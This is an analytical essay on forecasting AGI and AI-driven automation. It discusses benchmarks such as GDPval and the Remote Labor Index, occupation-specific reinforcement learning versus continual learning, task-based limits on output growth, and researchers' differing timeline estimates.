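Suppose an expert gives each seven-hour GDPval task to an AI, spends an hour checking the result, and redoes the task if the result is worse than their own work would have been. At the launch score of 47.6%, a task would take the expert 4.7 hours on average (1 + 0.524 × 7). At 84.9%, it would take 2.1 hours, and at 100% it would take one. The expert would then be seven times as fast at these tasks, but the employer would still need someone to check the results.

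The tasks also cover only part of each job. An occupation could qualify for GDPval even if 40% of its work was not digital. If AI did the other 60% instantly, the worker would be 2.5 times as productive (1/0.4) but would still be needed for the rest. GDPval also leaves out digital tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or conversations with other people. The RLI leaves out tutoring, project management and anything else that requires dealing with clients or a team. In both tests the AI gets one set of instructions and hands in one result, so neither shows whether it could respond to a manager's criticism or improve at the job over several months.

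Mazeika and colleagues are more willing to draw conclusions about general ability. They argue that an AI able to automate all current remote work, without having trained specifically for the test, would probably have many of people's general skills and could learn new jobs as they appeared. But the RLI covers far less than all remote work. Its 240 projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and they accept that an AI could score 100% on the RLI and still do worse than people at work the test omits.

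Newer tests don't remove this problem. In February 2026, the best model scored 30% on APEX-Agents, a test of tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists a top score of 75.5% on a revised version. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test in November on which the best model scores only 12%. The researchers chose fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government, real estate and insurance, because they expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from a few sectors. That is a sensible way to forecast revenue, but a forecast of AGI has to cover the omitted fields too.

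Low scores are more informative about AGI than high ones. An AI that fails most of the RLI can't do nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled humans, because skilled humans did every project in it. The date AI passes the RLI is therefore roughly the earliest date for AGI. In the eight months or so between launch and July 2026, the odds of completing a project (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose about sevenfold. At that rate, the best model would complete half the projects in early 2027 and 90% in autumn 2027. If the score instead keeps rising by 13 points every eight months, those dates become early 2028 and early 2030. Both calculations start from just six completed projects and include gains from better test conditions. The score that would match human ability is also unclear, because a second skilled freelancer would sometimes do worse work than the first,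 and the leaderboard doesn't show how often.

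## Whether automating much of the economy requires general capability

An AI that fails most freelance projects isn't AGI, but an AI could do much of the economy's work without being AGI. Developers could train models for bookkeeping, then insurance claims, then video editing, and so on until they covered most paid work. If that is possible, large-scale automation could come years before AGI. If most jobs instead depend on learning things that no developer could have taught in advance, the two should arrive close together.

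### Two senses of "general"

A model can be general because it can do many tasks or because it can quickly learn new ones. Developers can build the first kind of generality task by task, since a model that has practised 10,000 office tasks can do those and very similar ones. A new employee who starts out knowing none of a firm's procedures and learns them within a month has the second kind.

Cognitive work keeps changing, so a model that can do nearly all of it today will be able to do less over time unless it learns on the job or is retrained. Suppose a model can do 95% of cognitive tasks, and each year a tenth of all tasks change in ways it can't handle. Without new training, it could do about 86% after one year and 77% after two. If developers retrained it every three months, it would lose only two or three percentage points between versions. Frequent retraining could therefore substitute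 for learning on the job, provided that someone collected data on every change.

### Software engineering, where targeted training has gone furthest

Programming suits targeted training because a computer can test new code in seconds and the internet holds a vast amount of code to learn from. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters on software tasks with many steps. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per problem, rose from 11% to 39%. It scored nearly as well, 35% and 31%, on two monthly sets from another collection of software problems, so what it had learned was not specific to one benchmark. But all the tests were software problems, so the result doesn't show whether such training would work for other jobs.

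Being good at coding tasks isn't enough to replace an engineer. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that models already beat most engineers on narrow coding tasks but still needed close supervision. The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated work for AI labs to use in reinforcement learning. Barnett and Besiroglu had earlier developed the Direct Approach at Epoch AI.

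They attribute much of the problem to grading. Passing tests doesn't show whether an agent understood a customer's vague request or avoided an early decision that would be hard to reverse, so developers can't easily reward a model for doing these parts of the job well.

An AI that takes over coding still leaves engineers the rest of their job. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, already produce nearly all machine code, yet employment in software grew over the past 25 years. Erdil and colleagues expected AI to have a similar effect at first, with engineers spending less time writing code and more time planning features, testing and coordinating with other teams. They said software engineering might be one of the first white-collar jobs to be automated and also one of the last, because replacing engineers entirely would require an AI that can do almost anything a person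 does at a computer.

AI companies' experience fits this view so far. Anthropic's staff merge far more code than they used to, but the company still employs engineers to direct the AI agents. The Automated Coder only has to replace people's coding, so a forecast of when it will arrive is not a forecast of when software engineering will end.

### The case for automating one group of jobs at a time

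Training models one job at a time requires no new scientific idea. Developers first train a model on records of professionals at work, so that it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to have successes to reward. The reinforcement learning then takes place in a simulated workplace, called a training environment, with the software, files and objectives of a real job. Once the model has the skill, a company can run any number of copies. Because occupations overlap (nearly all office workers use email and spreadsheets, for example), each new group of jobs should cost less to add.

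The wages at stake could pay for a lot of occupation-specific training. Workers in each of GDPval's 44 occupations earn a combined $68 billion a year on average. A company that spent $1 billion training a model for an occupation of that size could recover the money by doing 1.5% of the occupation's work for a year at the same pay, ignoring the cost of running the model.

Companies are already investing on this basis. In August 2026, Google was reportedly discussing a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion, or over $40 million per employee (Dina, 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*). By September, it had finished hiring the company's talent (IT之家, 2026, *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板*). Another startup, Plato, raised $16 million in October to build simulated jobs for agents, with Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, among its backers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato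 raises $16M to build fake offices*). The Mechanize price shows how much Google values training for code, but it is much weaker evidence that the method will work for nursing administration or event planning.

Supplying enough environments is a serious obstacle. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimated how much practice a model would need if a company spent as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. DeepSeek-R1 had trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person spending five minutes on each would need about six years to do them without a break. Using a thousand times as much computation in the same way would require about 6,000 years' worth of tasks, which they rounded to 10,000 because the estimate is rough.

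Ten thousand years is 88 million hours, or about 11 million tasks of eight hours each. If each task took an engineer a week to build, the full set would take more than 200,000 years of work. Building them also requires skill. Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* says that low-paid contractors could label data for early chatbots, but teaching AI to manage large software projects takes full-time specialists.

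The founders' solution is replication training, in which a model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. The internet is full of software to copy, and grading is fairly objective because the two programs either behave alike or don't, though writing thorough tests takes considerable effort. AI can also help build environments. Mechanize says its engineers spend most of their time prompting coding agents instead of writing code themselves.

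Replication training doesn't solve the problem for jobs that leave no such product to copy. Calming an angry client is one example, because a program can't compare two ways of doing it as it can compare two encryption tools. Barnett and colleagues doubted that the method would be enough to automate all labour, because a model that can build complex software from precise instructions might still be poor at management and planning in other areas.

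### The case that broad automation needs general models

Mechanize's founders don't expect to automate jobs one by one forever. Erdil and colleagues called the weak transfer from reinforcement learning "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem". Barnett and colleagues compared reinforcement learning in 2025 to language models before GPT-3, when developers had to adapt a model separately for each task. GPT-3 was trained on so much varied text that it could often do a new task after a few examples.

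They expected training across thousands of varied environments to do the same for agents. Models would adapt quickly to unfamiliar work, and companies could eventually put them into real jobs, where the models would learn from their own successes and failures. On this view, broad training produces the ability to learn, so the two senses of "general" are no longer alternatives.

Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in Mechanize, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Labs were paying for environments that taught models to use a browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, without first practicing every program they might use. If models won't soon be able to learn that way, he argued, AGI isn't near.

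Patel describes a conversation between an AI researcher and a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said that image classification was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses why employers value people. A colleague can explain each small task to a new person, who will learn it, so the laboratory doesn't have to build one training system for the way it prepares slides and another for its next task.

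Suppose a training set for one laboratory's slides costs $50,000 and saves a biologist 50 hours a year, worth $3,000.

| Situation | Yearly saving | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, $50,000 to build | $3,000 | 17 years |
| 10,000 laboratories with identical slides | $30 million | less than a day |
| One laboratory, $500 to build | $3,000 | 2 months |

Training in advance is worthwhile for tasks that many people share, while learning on the job matters for tasks specific to one workplace. The last row complicates this division, because if AI agents could build training sets cheaply enough, job-by-job training could also cover workplace-specific tasks, unless those tasks changed again within weeks. Patel says many tasks do change that quickly, since a person's work varies from day to day.

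Nobody has measured how much working time goes to each kind of task. But outside contractors were much slower than the maintainers of METR's code, which suggests that local knowledge is valuable.

Patel's either-or argument is weaker as a forecast of automation than of AGI, because a company can earn a great deal from shared tasks while its models remain unable to learn local ones. In December 2025, Patel expected that by 2030 labs would have made significant progress on continual learning and that models would be starting to earn hundreds of billions of dollars. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year and their revenue was still growing severalfold a year, so coverage has produced more revenue, sooner, than Patel expected.

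Patel also rejects slow adoption as the main reason AI hasn't spread further. Skilled immigrants start work at once in an unfamiliar economy. An AI with human abilities should be even easier to hire, because it could read all of a company's messages in minutes and its employer could copy it after a successful trial. The comparison is fair for AGI, but current models still need people to set them up.

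### Continual learning by late 2026

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after deployment. Developers normally freeze a model's weights before releasing it. The model can still use instructions, examples and notes that fit into the text it reads for a task, but it loses what it learned from them once that text is gone. A firm can save the notes and supply them again, which works well for facts and procedures that someone can write down. It works less well for skills such as judging whether a video's pacing is right.

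Updating the model itself would help, but only if it learned from few enough examples. If a person needs five or ten examples to learn a task, an agent that needed a hundred times as many would need 500 to 1,000. Many copies doing the same job could pool their experience. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Patel quotes, imagines agents bringing what they learn at work back to a central model, which developers then train on all of it. That would first improve skills common to many workplaces, so a single laboratory with unusual slides would see little improvement at first.

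There are commercial obstacles too. If every customer's copy learned different things, an AI company would have to store and run thousands of separate models. When it released a better base model a few months later, customers would have to transfer what their copies had learned to the new model or start again.

In 2025, Patel predicted that labs would probably release something called continual learning during 2026, and that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) says that, as of 24 November 2026, models still lacked basic learning abilities, which made them less productive. GPT-6 could solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, Patel wrote, but "can't be my video editor". Models' poor results on video projects in the Remote Labor Index are consistent with that complaint,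 but they don't show whether the cause is poor learning or poor perception.

Benchmark results rarely show how fast an AI learns, because most tests start each task afresh. Patel suggests measuring how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, which people do very fast. Ege Erdil of Mechanize, now at Google DeepMind, expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game shop (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Forecasters would also need to know how long the AI had to play, because a model that wins after ten hours has learned much as a person does, whereas one that needs 10,000 hours has only widened the range of tasks it covers.

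### How the remaining tasks limit output

Economists often model production as a set of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. If finished work needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, the ones that machines can't do limit the total. When machines take over a share f of working time at no cost, output can rise at most by a factor of:

maximum gain = 1 / (1 − f)

Suppose a firm's 100 employees spend 80% of their time on research and drafting and 20% advising clients in person. AI takes over the research and drafting at no cost, but it can't do the advising. If everyone moves to advising, the firm has five times as many hours for it and can serve five times as many clients. Making the AI ten times faster wouldn't increase that number, because advising is now the only limit. If AI took over 90% of the work, the firm could serve at most ten times as many clients, and at 99%, a hundred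 times as many.

The fivefold gain depends on displaced workers being able to do the remaining work. Suppose instead that 80 of the employees only research and draft, while the other 20 only advise.

| What happens after automation | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| None of the 80 can advise clients | 1 time |
| Half of them can | 3 times |
| All of them can | 5 times |
| All can, but checking the AI takes 10% of the old total time | 3.3 times |
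| All can, and the firm redesigns the service to need half as much advice | 10 times |

In the first row, the firm saves 80 salaries but serves no more clients. In the last row, it exceeds the fivefold ceiling without a better AI, for instance by replacing routine meetings with written answers. Some of the largest gains from electrification similarly came after factories changed their layout.

Customers may also accept a different mix of machine and human work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the proportions are fixed. Between zero and one, if every displaced worker can move and automated work is unlimited, the ceiling becomes:

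maximum gain = (1 / (1 − f))^(1 / (1 − σ))

With 80% automated and a σ of 0.5, output could rise up to 25-fold. At a σ of one or more, output has no ceiling. The simple fivefold limit therefore applies only to an economy that keeps making the same things in the same way.

Output growing at 30% a year, the rate in Cotra's definition of transformative AI, would take about six years to reach that fivefold limit. AI could therefore meet the definition for several years while people still did a fifth of the work. The period is shorter if AI automates only cognitive tasks. If those tasks take up half of all working time and AI automates 80% of them, it has automated only 40% of the total. The limit is then 1.7-fold, which output would reach in about two years at the same growth rate.

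Full automation differs in kind from partial automation because no human tasks are left to slow the rest, and machines can help build more machines. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that many growth models predict growth of 20% a year or more under full automation, and that some predict infinite output in finite time. Those models also require robots to do physical work. Real economies would run into other limits, such as energy and land, so the infinite result mainly shows how much growth depends on automating the last few tasks.

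The distinction between tasks and jobs also appears in forecasts of narrow scope. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher predicts when AI will complete particular assignments from their job well enough that they would want to use the results. One assignment is rebuilding the web interface for a complex economic model. The researcher stresses that these forecasts do not mean they will lose their job by early 2029.

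Erdil and Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that most of the economic value will come from automating ordinary work rather than research. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a summary with criticisms, gives one of their reasons, which is that research and development has contributed only about 20% of growth in labour productivity. If productivity grows by 2% a year and research accounts for a fifth of that, quintupling research's contribution would raise growth to 3.6%.

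But AI research, unlike past research, produces systems that can do other jobs. The historical 20% leaves out this effect, so it's a poor guide to how automated AI research would affect growth, though it works well for faster drug discovery.

### Whether needing a new method puts AGI far away

Many sceptics accept that AI will automate more tasks but think that AGI requires a new paradigm, a method as different from today's as language models were from what came before. They often infer from this that AGI is far off. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes that inference in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026).

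Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last advance of some size came a years ago, the rule gives the chance of waiting more than t further years for the next one:

chance of waiting longer than t = a / (a + t)

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nine years before Alexander's essay. The rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three (the chance of a longer wait than three years is 9/12, or 75%). For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance is 50% within 16 years and 25% within about five. So someone who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough of either size should still take seriously the possibility of AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

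The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another transformer-sized advance, and more than 48 years for one the size of deep learning. The formula rules out confidence that AGI is distant, but it doesn't show that AGI is near. It estimates the wait for any advance of a given size, which may not be the one required for AGI. If only half of such advances would give models human-like learning, the chance that one arrives within three years and is of the right kind is about 12%.

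Alexander expects the next wait to be shorter than the rule suggests, because there are many more AI researchers and AI will soon help them. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time increasing computation. They have now done that, so they could give a new method vast resources immediately. Alexander also argues that companies have little reason to change methods while language models keep improving. If progress stopped, they would try the alternatives they already had, and progress would resume from about where it had left off.

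This is less secure than the claim that a breakthrough could come soon. The turn to reasoning models fits the pattern, since it came just as returns from pretraining seemed to be falling. But developers built reasoning models on top of pretrained language models. Some critics think a continual learner can't be built that way, because it would have to learn by something other than imitating text from the beginning. It might then need new kinds of data, and chips alone wouldn't let it start at the level language models had reached. Others reply that today's models already learn in ways besides imitation, and that companies neglect continual learning mainly because a fixed model is easier to sell.

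The historical average matters less than whether AI can find the missing method itself. In 2025, Patel thought it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover the algorithm for AGI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he says he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

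Patel hasn't concluded that models can already learn as people do. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours even though there is little evidence that it can ask profound new questions. He thinks AI research needs such questions even less than mathematics does, because labs mostly want to know whether a change improves training, and they can test that by experiment. Several researchers had worked on attention before the 2017 paper that made it the central mechanism of the transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, thinks someone could have combined the existing ideas two years earlier. Persistent AI that knows the whole literature might find many such combinations.

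Cindy Wu objects that someone first has to choose what to measure, and that finding a measure models can't exploit is most of the work. Patel replies that pretraining loss, open mathematical problems and unfamiliar video games already measure general progress. Of these, games are the most relevant to continual learning. But a method that learns games quickly might not learn a client's preferences, which change slowly and aren't scored by anyone.

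In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) takes a position between Alexander's and the sceptics'. He agrees that models will become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He expects this to make ideas much easier to test, but doesn't expect the resulting models to be dramatically different in nature. He thinks good ideas will become scarcer than good execution. Progress would then depend on a kind of judgement that METR still finds weaker in models than their coding.

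A shortage of data from other occupations could also hold AI back. If automating a job took a million recorded attempts of eight hours each, a thousand workers would need four years to produce them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI researchers, human or artificial, would first develop algorithms that need less data. If the new algorithms needed a hundredth as much, the same workers could finish in about two weeks. This works only if researchers can develop those algorithms using the data they already have. Forethought expects data shortages to slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. Tadepalli thinks a bottleneck is plausible for tasks without clear measures of success, but hasn't studied it enough to take a firm position.

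### Which dates move

If automation and general capability come apart, the dates that depend on learning move, while the others hardly change.

| Milestone | Effect if models gain coverage but still learn poorly on the job |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Little change, because code is plentiful and easy to test |
| Automated AI research | Some delay if research judgement has to come from experience |
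| Automation of much office work | Earlier for shared tasks, much later for local ones |
| AGI | Later, perhaps by many years |
| Very fast economic growth | Possible for a few years, until the remaining tasks limit it |

If job-by-job training works but models remain poor at learning, large economic effects should come before AGI. Patel's new forecast reverses that order. If automated researchers soon discover how to make models learn well, AGI could exist before companies have automated most office work with older methods. Small effects on employment in 2027 would then be weak evidence that AGI was far away. Mowshowitz separates the date at which AI gains an ability from the date at which it affects the physical world, and the gap would be larger in Patel's scenario.

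People who agree about training methods can still give very different dates, as Mechanize's founders have. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* records an earlier discussion of when US economic growth would exceed 5% a year, in which Barnett's median was around 2035 to 2040 and Erdil's was around 2055 to 2060. In November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Full automation is a more demanding milestone than 5% growth, so his expectations have probably moved earlier by more than the 15 to 20 years between his two estimates.

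Erdil expects a later date than Daniel Kokotajlo mainly because he doubts AI can improve itself very far with fixed supplies of chips and real-world data. Patel reports that Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance of an intelligence explosion of this kind within three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. So although Erdil's median is 2040, he still gives a sizeable chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2030. He puts most of the remaining probability on slower progress that depends on more data, more chips and the use of AI in ordinary jobs.
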